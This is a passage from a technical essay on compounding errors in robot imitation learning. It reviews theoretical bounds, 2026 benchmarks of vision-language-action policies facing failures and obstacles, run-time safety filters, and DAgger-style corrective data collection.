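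Even so, they constructed a family of such systems in which a cloned policy can fail badly. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the distance error that a good learner reaches on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. For any learning method that produces a smooth policy without state-dependent randomness, there is a system in the family on which

$$\text{extra cost in a rollout} \;\ge\; C\,\min\!\big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \text{a cap}\big\}$$

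where $C$ is a constant and the cap depends on how abruptly the policy may change its output. The factor $1.05^T$ doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 after 100 steps. In the cases where $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, lengthening a task by 100 steps therefore multiplies this minimum cost by 131, unless it reaches the cap first. To bring it back down, an engineer with 200 demonstrations would need about 26,000.

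The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations. It covers behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data with a score for each step. It still holds if the learner knows the cost function.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on one of these systems in simulation. As training continued, a cloned policy's loss on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in rollouts. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the system was stable and recovered from random pushes by itself. More elaborate policies, including ones that commit to several actions at a time, avoided much of the drop in performance.

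### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

A vehicle whose steering may or may not be reversed illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the only recordings show someone driving perfectly straight with the wheel centred. They would look the same whether or not the steering was reversed. A policy trained on them will make some small error and end up slightly to the left. It then has to steer, but the recordings don't show which way to turn the wheel. If it turns the wrong way, each correction pushes it further off.

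With a vehicle like this, a policy could at least leave the wheel alone. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a subtler example with two systems, both of which would settle down if the policy did nothing. Each system has two coordinates. The demonstrations vary only the second, and the two experts respond to it identically. In the first system, the first coordinate would grow on its own, but its link to the second keeps it in check. The experts' demonstrated behaviour cancels that link. Each expert compensates by reacting to the first coordinate in its own way, which these demonstrations never show.

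The demonstrations therefore give a policy that copies them no guidance on how to react to the first coordinate. If the strength of this reaction is $a$ and the construction's one free parameter is set to 0.5, each step multiplies an offset in the first coordinate by $1.5 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.875$ in the second.

| Policy's reaction $a$ | Factor per step, system 1 | Factor per step, system 2 |
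|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (expert in system 1) | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875 (expert in system 2) | 2.375 | 0 |
| 0 (no reaction) | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| −0.3125 (best compromise) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

An offset shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. System 1 needs $a$ below −0.5 and system 2 needs $a$ above −0.125, so no single value works for both. Even with the best compromise value, an offset of one millimetre grows to about three centimetres in 20 steps. The learner cannot tell which system it is in, because the recordings would be the same for both.

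To ensure that an offset occurs, the full construction starts some runs in a separate region where the expert's command is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The resulting error pushes the robot slightly along the coordinate that never varies in the recordings.

A less simple policy can avoid this problem. For example, one that remembers its last command and sees the result could work out which system it is in and adjust. But Simchowitz and colleagues also studied systems that are unstable unless the expert controls them, such as a broom balanced on one hand. They proved that in some cases the extra cost grows at least as fast as $2^T\varepsilon_n$ until it reaches a fixed limit, however the learner uses the demonstrations and however complicated its policy is.

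For a horizon of 100 steps, the theorem requires a state with at least 43 dimensions. The positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm make up 14, and those of a rigid box add 12. The proof therefore does not cover one arm moving one box for 100 steps, though scenes with several loose objects have enough dimensions. The theorem also describes the worst system in a family, and nobody has shown that ordinary tasks such as stacking boxes resemble that system.

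Their positive result is that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's own states are sufficiently spread out. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to the horizon. Spread out means, roughly, that at every step after the first, the recorded states fill a region smoothly and vary in every direction. In the steering example, a driver who weaves a little has to steer back, so the recordings show which way the wheel works.

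This is a problem for nominal demonstrations, because a skilled operator's demonstrations cover a narrow range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues mention adding random noise to the expert's commands as one way to spread the data, in systems where the commands can influence every part of the state. That condition probably holds for the gripper's position, but the arm's commands have no comparable influence on where the worker stands. Even with noise added, the worker would be at the labelling table in every recording.

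### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues show that the horizon need not matter if the learner can imitate the expert so closely that whole runs of the two are hard to tell apart. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this closeness may be out of reach when commands are continuous and the expert acts without randomness, since a policy can be very near the expert at every step and never match it exactly.

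Some robot models round every command to one of a fixed list of values, which makes exact matches possible. But rounding introduces a small error at each step, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also grow exponentially in the systems they study.

Real operators fall somewhere between the two cases. Suppose an operator's commands vary randomly by about five millimetres, and the policy's commands vary in the same way but are centred 0.05 millimetres to one side. Telling the two apart would take on the order of 10,000 recorded commands, so the policy is close to the operator even in the strict sense. The random variation also spreads out the recorded states, at least a little. A somewhat unsteady operator may therefore be a better teacher than a perfectly steady one, as long as the unsteadiness does not ruin the task.

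A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such a policy's extra cost is at most a constant times the distance error, regardless of the horizon. This corresponds to the first row of the drift table, where $g$ is 0.9. As with constraint inference, assuming known dynamics is more realistic for a bare arm than for a box that may slip.

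Whether a small error grows depends on how the policy reacts when it is slightly off course, and clean demonstrations contain little evidence about that. Many robots trained by behavior cloning do finish their tasks, which suggests that their reactions are often good enough.

### From unfamiliar to hazardous

These theorems limit how far a policy's total cost can exceed the expert's. They don't specifically address physical hazards, such as injuring a worker's hand or breaking a box. A state that nobody demonstrated may be safe. For example, if the gripper drifts five centimetres to the left above an empty stretch of conveyor, the state is unfamiliar but harmless.

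Whether this drift is hazardous depends on what surrounds the path. In the drift model with $g = 1.05$, the offset passes five centimetres after 67 steps. If the shelf's upright is five centimetres from the operator's usual path, the arm hits it two-thirds of the way through the 100-step move. If the operator always left 30 centimetres of clearance, the same errors cause no collision during the move. The operator's caution therefore protects the robot, but only against hazards the operator kept away from.

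The bounds also don't give the share of departures that end in harm. Suppose the arm moves 200 boxes a day and 9.5% of its runs contain a mistake, as in the worked example. About 19 runs a day then leave the operator's states. If one in 1,000 of these injures somebody, an injury happens roughly every 53 days. If one in 100,000 does, an injury happens about every 14 years. Both rates are consistent with the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and estimating the actual rate would take data on what the policy does after it departs.

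Some accidents also happen without compounding errors. A single command to keep lowering the box onto a worker's hand is enough, even when the offset is zero. A bound on how errors accumulate over 100 steps has little bearing on that outcome.

The theorems also don't cover hazards that come from outside, but for a different reason. Each theorem compares the policy with the expert in the same environment, with the same starting states and dynamics. Even a policy that copies the morning's operator perfectly has no guarantee once the worker reaches under a descending box.

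## What do current policies do in states their training data left out?

Researchers have to test policies in states that nobody demonstrated, because the theorems give no guarantee there. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly in simulation and mostly with objects rather than people in the way. Policies often repeated a movement that had just failed, or kept to their usual path and hit whatever stood there, but the tests give less evidence about why.

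### After a failed step

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Three were VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA), and the fourth, ACT, learns by behaviour cloning without vision-language pretraining. The tasks were to move a pen across the table, put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, pack snacks into a box, and insert a pen into a holder. They fine-tuned every policy on 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each task, for 320 episodes in all.

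They counted a recovery when a policy returned to a valid state after a failure and continued the task without help. The table adds 95% intervals, which treat the opportunities as independent.

| Policy | Episodes completed (of 80) | Recovery opportunities | Recoveries | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 26 | 8 | 30.77% | 17% to 50% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 8 | 20.51% | 11% to 36% |
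| ACT | 27 | 31 | 2 | 6.45% | 2% to 21% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 31 | 1 | 3.23% | 1% to 16% |

The gap between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be due to chance. Even the best rate may be overstated, because the count of opportunities doesn't seem to fit its definition. Yu and Qiu define an opportunity as any failure event, but they list 31 for ACT, which failed in 53 episodes, and do not explain which failures they left out. If every failed episode counted as an opportunity, π0.5's rate would be at most 8 in 43, or 19%.

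Yu and Qiu sorted the failures into four types:

- **Grasp instability:** the gripper misses the object or lets it slip.
- **Repetition loop:** the arm repeats a movement without making progress.
- **State mismatch:** the policy continues as if a failed step had worked, for example by carrying an empty gripper to the box.
- **Precision misalignment:** the arm does the right thing but not accurately enough.

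The paper describes giving each failed episode one main failure type, but the counts overlap so much that most episodes must have received several. Repetition loops appear in 171 of the 181 failed episodes. State mismatch appears in 52 of ACT's 53 failures and in 16 of π0.5's 35.

Eleven of the 19 recoveries came from one task, packing snacks, which had 62 opportunities to recover. Sorting blocks by colour had 39 opportunities and one recovery. A snack that the gripper misses usually stays roughly where it was, so the scene probably still looks like the start of a demonstrated grasp. If so, the policy can recover by grasping as it learned to.

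Nobody was in danger in these tasks, but a state mismatch could be dangerous elsewhere. If the box-moving arm drops its box and continues to the shelf, the box stays on the floor where the worker walks.

### Starting from a failure

Yu and Qiu had to wait for failures to occur, but Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a simulated benchmark, FSR-Bench, in which every episode begins in a failed state. They ran policies without recovery behaviour, measured how far the gripper or object was out of place when a grasp or placement failed, and fitted probability distributions to these offsets. For each test episode, they draw a new offset, apply it partway through a normal run and let the simulation continue, so a badly placed object may tip over.

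The benchmark has 36 scenarios for multi-armed tasks. Twenty-one are easy, such as a missed grasp that one corrective movement can fix. The 15 hard ones include tipped and dropped objects, and need several steps or coordination between the arms. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 trials at each difficulty level for each of five tasks.

| Policy | Easy, policy alone | Easy, with CARE | Hard, policy alone | Hard, with CARE |
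|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| π0-FAST | 24.4% | 32.6% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| RDT-1B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

Xiao and colleagues had trained all of these policies on 50 corrective recordings for each type of recovery, which is more relevant training than most policies get. A policy trained only on nominal demonstrations would presumably do worse.

CARE is a monitoring system that compares the three-dimensional positions of the gripper, the object and the target. When something is out of place, it gives the policy a short instruction, such as to grasp again, and the same policy carries out the movement. In the easy scenarios, this prompting raised π0's recovery rate by 18 percentage points, which means that in some of its failures π0 could make the correction but did not start it. The gains were smaller in the hard scenarios.

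### Obstacles that no demonstration contained

SafeLIBERO is a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to a standard set of manipulation tasks. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, used it to test a version of π0.5 that had learned the tasks without the added obstacles. They ran 1,600 episodes, 50 in each of 32 scenarios covering 16 tasks. The policy avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes. It completed the task in 49.1% and did so without a collision in 18.3%, so it hit something in nearly two-thirds of the runs that a normal benchmark would count as successes.

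Wilkinson and colleagues then put a run-time filter between the policy and the motors. The filter uses depth data to map the occupied space and computes a function $h$ that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. At each control step it looks for joint velocities $v$ as close as possible to the policy's own, $v_\pi$, subject to a limit at many points $i$ on the arm and the object it holds. In simplified form:

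$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v - v_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_i \ge -\alpha\, h_i$$

The constraint makes the arm slow down as it gets close to the obstacle. If $h$ were the distance to the obstacle and $\alpha$ were 2 per second, the gripper could approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away.

With the filter, the same policy avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes and completed 55.5% of the tasks, 52.1% without a collision. The simulator supplied noise-free depth data, which a real robot would not have. On one group of tasks the filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because it pushes the arm off the paths the policy learned.

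They also fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical arm on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl with no obstacles. On a cluttered table, the policy completed the task but struck several objects. With the filter, it completed the task without striking any. They give no trial counts, so this shows only that the filter can work on hardware.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO with a stricter criterion that counts an episode as a collision if the hazard moves by more than a millimetre. The policy collided in 83.44% of 1,600 episodes. Few of these collisions were light touches, as the median displacement was about 15 centimetres.

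Agarwal also made the hazards move. In one set of conditions, the hazard slid away to a fixed distance and stopped. Each of these conditions had 624 episodes.

| Distance the hazard moved | π0.5's collision rate |
|---|---|
| Did not move | 83.49% |
| 5 cm | 72.76% |
| 15 cm | 53.04% |
| 30 cm | 45.99% |

The further the hazard moved, the less often the arm hit it. We would expect this from an arm that follows its usual path whether or not something is there, although the experiment does not prove that π0.5 ignored the hazard.

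Agarwal's filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and adjusts any command that would bring one of them too close to the hazard. Across six motion conditions, it cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. Agarwal also tested four placement tasks on a physical SO-101 arm with a bottle or box in the way, running each task four times with the filter and four times without it.

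| | Touched the hazard | Completed the placement |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| π0.5 with the filter | 3 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

If the filter made no difference, a gap in contacts this large would occur in about 1% of such experiments, assuming the episodes are independent. But a person moved the hazard by hand, so conditions may have varied between runs. When the filter cannot find a safe command, it executes the policy's original one. Near people, stopping would usually be safer.

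### How close the policy is to a safe action

A less intrusive remedy would be to use the policy's second choice whenever its first is dangerous. This works only if the policy ranks a safe action nearly as high as the dangerous one. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) checked this for mobile robots in *Successful but Unsafe*. In their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, six published navigation agents followed written directions along 1,839 routes in simulated homes.

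Five of the agents score several possible actions at each decision. Among the decisions that led towards a collision, only 0.4% to 4.0% had a safe alternative within 10 score points of the agent's choice. On a second set of routes, the highest figure was 8.3%. The agents that choose among single moves could always have turned on the spot, which cannot cause a collision in this simulator, but they usually scored turning far below the forward step.

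The agents' own scores also predicted collisions poorly. Pham and colleagues measured how well different signals predicted a collision within the next three moves, using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen risky decision gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Signals from the agents' scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.673, and distances from a depth camera from 0.759 to 0.832. A signal below 0.5 can still be of some use if its values are reversed, but the direction differed between agents, so an engineer would have to calibrate each agent separately.

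When the simulator was set to stop a robot that hit an obstacle, 82.3% to 99.3% of the blocked forward steps came at a position and heading where an earlier step had already failed. One agent, ETP-R1, retried failed steps 28,428 times without success. This resembles the repetition loops on the SO-101 arm. A robot that has not moved receives nearly the same image again, and a policy given the same input tends to output the same action.

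In VLN-SAFE, a collision means only that the simulator's map of walkable space cut a step short. Pham and colleagues did not measure force, and the homes contained no moving people, so their figures measure how often the agents touch things but not how much harm they would do.

### Does general knowledge fill the gap?

A VLA may well have learned from its web pretraining that a bottle standing on a can will fall if someone pulls the can away. If this knowledge could influence the robot's actions, a warning in the instruction might be enough to make the robot use it.

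Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, tested this with 97 simulated tasks, each of which has a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. They ran π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also predict future states, DreamZero and Cosmos3, without further training. The simulated arm was the same kind as in the DROID recordings. Each policy received three versions of every instruction: the plain task, the task with a general request to be safe, and the task with a description of the specific hazard and what to do about it. They ran 30 rollouts per task and policy for each version, a total of 11,640 rollouts per version.

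| Instruction | Task completed | Completed safely | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task | 33.74% | 9.84% | 69.66% |
| With a general request to be safe | 33.68% | 10.11% | 68.87% |
| With the specific hazard described | 22.02% | 5.91% | 71.56% |

The general request changed almost nothing. The specific warning, which for the coffee can was to move the bottle first, made the policies worse at the task and no safer overall. In tasks where the robot must deal with a hazard before moving its target, the policies went wrong about 91% of the time with or without the warning. The warning raised violations while the arm was moving from 67.92% to 77.94%, but reduced hazards left behind after the task from 52.11% to 45.72%.

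Demonstration datasets mostly pair an instruction with the movement that fulfils it, so a warning about what must not happen yet is probably another kind of input that the training data left out. The specific warnings may have confused the policies for that reason.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models with web pretraining can recognise a collision. It covers GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which are vision-language models rather than robot policies. The benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses simulated clips of a robot moving around a home with a person in it. In one task, the model classifies the robot in each clip as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips,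 split evenly among the three answers.

They scored the models by macro-F1. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the three answers. Random guessing would score about 33%. The best score on either task was 56%, by GPT-5.5 on the task about the robot's current state. A human expert scored 74% on that task.

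Contact with the surroundings was the hardest to recognise. On average, the models identified 21% of the clips in which the robot touched furniture or a wall, and 39% of those in which it touched the person. They also raised many false alarms. GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77.3% of near misses when given colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head.

The camera views cause some of the difficulty. The human expert also did badly at recognising contact with the surroundings when limited to these two views, because neither showed the robot's whole body. Newer models may do better, but they still cannot recognise contacts that the images do not show.

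A model also has to recognise danger in time to act on it. In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues tested how well a monitor based on GPT-4.1 could judge whether a robot's movement needed correcting. It was right 71.4% of the time and took 3.4 seconds per answer, while their geometric monitor was right 93.8% of the time and took 0.24 seconds. An arm moving at 0.8 metres per second covers about 2.7 metres in 3.4 seconds, so the slower monitor could not protect a hand on the shelf unless the arm stopped to wait for each answer.

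These results do not measure what a VLA's own network has learned about danger. The network may contain useful information that does not affect its actions, or it may have lost some of that information during training on robot data. Still, the results suggest that web pretraining is not a dependable substitute for experience of hazardous states.

### Drift, missing data or lack of skill

When the box-moving arm hits a hand on the shelf, there are at least three possible explanations. Its own errors may have carried it to a position where its actions are unreliable. Or it was on its usual path, and no recording showed what to do about a hand. Or the policy is just not very good, and would have placed the box badly with nobody there. The remedies differ, and these tests mix the explanations in different ways:

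- On the SO-101 arm, low recovery rates may reflect a lack of skill. No policy completed more than 2 of its 20 colour-sorting episodes, so there was little competence to recover with.
- FSR-Bench removes the question of how the policy reached the failed state. But an offset the policy caused and a toppled object it never saw in training are both simply failed states there.
- In SafeLIBERO the obstacles are new to the policy, but a collision may also come from drift. Neither Wilkinson and colleagues nor Agarwal report how far the arm was from its demonstrated paths when it hit something.
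- In SafeStage, a policy can avoid a violation by failing early. GR00T left the fewest hazards behind after a task, in 39.33% of rollouts, but completed only 10.62% of the tasks.

Xiao and colleagues came closest to separating missing data from lack of skill. They trained two versions of π0 on equal amounts of data, with 150 nominal demonstrations per task and 50 extra recordings for each type of error. The extra recordings were further pieces of nominal demonstrations for one version and corrections from failed states for the other. Average success on five simulated tasks was 31.6% with the nominal extras and 40.8% with the corrections. Some of the failures were therefore due to missing experience, since the network could learn to avoid them. However, the comparison measured task success and did not test an obstacle that the training data left out.

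An experiment on the box-moving arm could separate all three. An engineer would fine-tune three copies of the same pretrained model:

1. One on the 200 recorded moves.
2. One on the same moves plus 50 more clean ones.
3. One on the same moves plus 50 in which the operator stops for a padded dummy hand or steers around it.

The engineer would then test every copy in four situations:

| | Nothing in the way | Dummy hand in the way |
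|---|---|---|
| **Arm on the operator's path** | Basic skill | Obstacle missing from the data |
| **Arm displaced by an error the first copy made in earlier runs** | Response to drift | Both at once |

The robot would replay a recorded move to put the arm on the operator's path, then give the policy control about a second before the arm would reach the hand, leaving the policy little time to drift. If the first copy still hits the hand, drift is not the main cause. The second and third copies had equal amounts of training data, so if the third avoids the hand and the second does not, the missing recordings were the problem.

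If the third copy also hits the hand, the cause may be the network, the number of recordings or the cameras. A person could test the cameras by driving the arm using only the robot's images, much as Wang and colleagues gave their expert the same clips as the models. If the person also hits the hand, more demonstrations recorded with the same cameras are unlikely to help.

The experiment would need more runs than most robot tests. Detecting a difference between contact rates of 50% and 30% takes about 93 runs per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. Testing three policies in four situations would therefore take 1,116 runs, or about 37 hours at two minutes each. Fine-tuning the same model twice can also give noticeably different policies, so the engineer should train several copies on each dataset, which multiplies the time. A simulator would be much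 faster, but only the physical arm has the real delays and sensor noise that affect whether it stops before the hand.

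## Does corrective data stop the drift?

A policy that drifts needs to learn how to steer back, which clean demonstrations rarely show. Operators can record an expert steering back, but it is hard to choose where to record, because each policy makes its own errors and an operator may misjudge where the arm will go wrong.

### Letting the policy choose the states

Ross and colleagues avoided the guesswork by letting the policy choose the states while the expert supplies the actions. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

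1. Record the expert's demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these state-action pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy lowers the gripper two centimetres to the left of a box, the operator supplies the missing correction in step 3, which is to move two centimetres to the right, and the next policy trains on it. If that policy goes wrong somewhere else, the next round adds corrections there too.

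If an engineer runs 20 box moves per round for ten rounds, at 100 decisions per move, the operator has to label 20,000 states. At two seconds each, the labelling takes about 11 hours.

Early policies may also wander into states that no later policy will visit, and labels for those states are of little use. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert do some of the driving in the early rounds. At each decision in round $i$, the robot executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learned policy's action otherwise:

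$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

Usually $\beta_1$ is 1, so the expert controls the robot throughout the first round, and $\beta$ then shrinks by a constant factor each round. The guarantee requires the average of $\beta$ over all rounds to approach zero, since otherwise the data would keep coming from states reached with the expert's help. If $\beta$ halves each round, it is about 0.002 in the tenth, and the learned policy then makes every decision in 82% of 100-decision runs.

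### Recoverability

The guarantee depends on the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This quantity is the recoverability, μ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it in terms of reward. In terms of cost, it is

$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\Big[\,Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_t^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later decision. The second term is the same cost when the expert also chooses the action at step $t$.

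If the gripper is two centimetres off and the operator needs five decisions to lift it and line it up again, the wrong action costs about 5. If the gripper opens too early at decision 60 and the box breaks, the remaining 40 decisions are wasted whoever makes them, so the wrong action costs about 40. (A low μ therefore means that mistakes are easy to recover from, which makes the name slightly confusing.)

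Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the probability that the policy and the expert disagree, averaged over the states that the policy itself reaches. The proof compares a series of mixed runs:

1. Let the policy make the first $t$ decisions of a run and the expert make the rest. With $t = 0$ the expert does everything, and the cost is $J(\pi^*)$. With $t = T$ the policy does everything, and the cost is $J(\pi)$.
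2. Now increase $t$ by one. The two mixed runs differ in a single decision, which the expert makes in one and the policy makes in the other. The expert finishes both.
3. If the policy and the expert agree on that decision, the costs are equal. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most μ. The expected difference is therefore at most μ times the probability of disagreement at that step.
4. Adding up these differences over all $T$ decisions gives $\mu T\varepsilon$.

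The quadratic bound uses only the policy's error in the expert's states, so it has to assume that every step after the first mistake could fail. Here the policy's error in its own states is known to be small, so each mistake counts only once, with weight μ.

The table uses the earlier value of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and assumes that any mistake costs at most five steps.

| Boxes in a row | Decisions ($T$) | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $\mu T\varepsilon$ with μ = 5 |
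|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

The comparison favors DAgger because the two columns use the same number for different error rates. A policy that disagrees with the operator at 0.1% of the operator's states may disagree at 1% of its own, even after several rounds of corrections, because it has to be right in many more states. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last column would start at 5 instead of 0.5, though it would still grow in proportion to the horizon.

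The advantage also disappears if mistakes cannot be undone. Foster and colleagues point out that μ can be as large as the horizon, which makes the bound quadratic again. Because μ is a maximum, one irreversible action is enough to make it large. The proof needs the limit only for actions that the policy takes, so an arm that never opens its gripper early can still have a useful bound, but an engineer would have to know that it never does.

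The theorem also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$. For a single box move, that is about 500 retrainings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ross and colleagues used 20 in their experiments.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a track that floats in space, so any large error sends the kart over the edge. The learned controller set the steering five times a second, using a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel version of the game image. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

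A controller trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the laps being nearly identical and containing no examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. An older method that chooses at random among several learned policies still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

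In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never included Mario standing right up against one. The cloned controller often got stuck in that position. DAgger collected the expert's labels for those states, and later controllers learned to jump free.

The Mario stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's best policy covered 2,980 units on average when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early data contained too many examples of Mario stuck in one place. Learning was clearly slower when the expert's share shrank by only a tenth each round, so some help is useful, but a lot of it delays the corrections that matter.

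In handwriting recognition, DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5%. This gain was smaller, probably because a wrong guess at one letter affects only a small part of the input for the next.

Foster and colleagues proved that querying the expert cannot guarantee better results than cloning with the logarithmic loss unless we assume more about the set of candidate policies. These results don't contradict that proof, because it concerns cases where some candidate copies the expert perfectly. A linear function of a tiny image cannot steer exactly as a person does, and the Mario controller could not see everything the planner saw. Robot policies usually can't copy their experts perfectly either. Foster and colleagues expect querying to help in practice, but say that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

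### Why people label badly when they are not driving

Unlike a planning program, a person may give different corrections when the robot doesn't carry them out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer well because they feel the result. A driver turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. When DAgger runs with β at zero, the driver's steering has no effect on the car, but the dataset still records it as correct.

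Letting the expert drive part of the time does not solve this. With β at 0.5, control switches between the expert and the robot at every second decision on average. The driver feels this as a delay in the steering, and people tend to respond to a delay by steering harder. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilots whose repeated overcorrections make an aircraft oscillate. They also point out that switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each is stable alone.

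In human-gated DAgger, the learned policy drives the vehicle until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The operator then takes full control, steers back to a safe state and returns control to the policy. Only the commands given during these takeovers go into the dataset, so every label comes from an operator who could feel the vehicle respond.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. The policy received measurements such as the car's position, its heading and the distance to the next parked car, not camera images. They cloned a policy from 10,000 labelled steps, then improved it over five rounds, each adding about 2,000 labels from more ordinary demonstrations, DAgger or the human-gated version.

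In simulation, the human-gated version learned fastest and most steadily. DAgger's policy became erratic in the later rounds, as β fell and the learned policy drove more. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels had deteriorated, although they did not measure this. They also ran the policies on a real car, with the parked cars simulated:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
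|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. If the third drove as far without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as about three collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues say they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions. The simulated results are the better evidence.

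The researchers also used the takeovers to find a warning signal. They trained several networks as one policy and measured how much the networks disagreed at each moment. They set a threshold at the average disagreement in the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, runs that started in states above the threshold had 7.5 collisions per kilometre, against 0.6 for runs that started below it. The signal depends only on the policy's own outputs, so a robot could in principle use it to decide when to hand over control.

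The $\mu T\varepsilon$ bound does not apply to human-gated data, because it requires labels from all the states that the policy reaches, and a gated dataset contains none from the stretches where the operator let the policy drive. If the operator misses a slow drift, no correction enters the data. Kelly and colleagues add that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise an unsafe situation and react to it quickly.

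### Corrections on an arm in contact with things

Taking over is harder when the robot is pressing on something. If an operator suddenly takes control of an arm that is pushing a book against a shelf, the force changes abruptly, and the recording may include an unintended jolt. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, designed an interface that leaves the policy running the arm while the operator pushes on a handle near the gripper. Software makes the arm yield like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons moves it about a centimetre. The operator can feel the motion the policy is commanding and presses a key to mark where each correction starts and ends.

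A force sensor also records the contact forces, because positions alone can misrepresent what the operator meant. Suppose the operator leans on the handle to press the book firmly against the shelf. The book cannot move any further, so the recorded position is the same for a light touch and a hard push. A policy that learned only this position would press too lightly once the operator let go, and the book might fall over.

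Xu and colleagues left the original policy unchanged and trained a small second network to adjust its output. The original policy plans about once a second from camera images. The small network runs 50 times a second, also receives the force readings, and outputs a change in position together with the force that the arm should feel. They trained each original policy on 150 demonstrations and each small network on 50 correction episodes, then ran 20 trials per task:

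| Task | Original policy | 95% interval | With corrections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping books upright on a shelf | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Fitting a belt onto two pulleys | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they may be somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues tried the small network both with and without the original policy's planned action as an input, and reported the better version for each task. The version with this input scored 100% on the books and 25% on the belt, while the version without it scored 75% and 70%. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance which version to choose.

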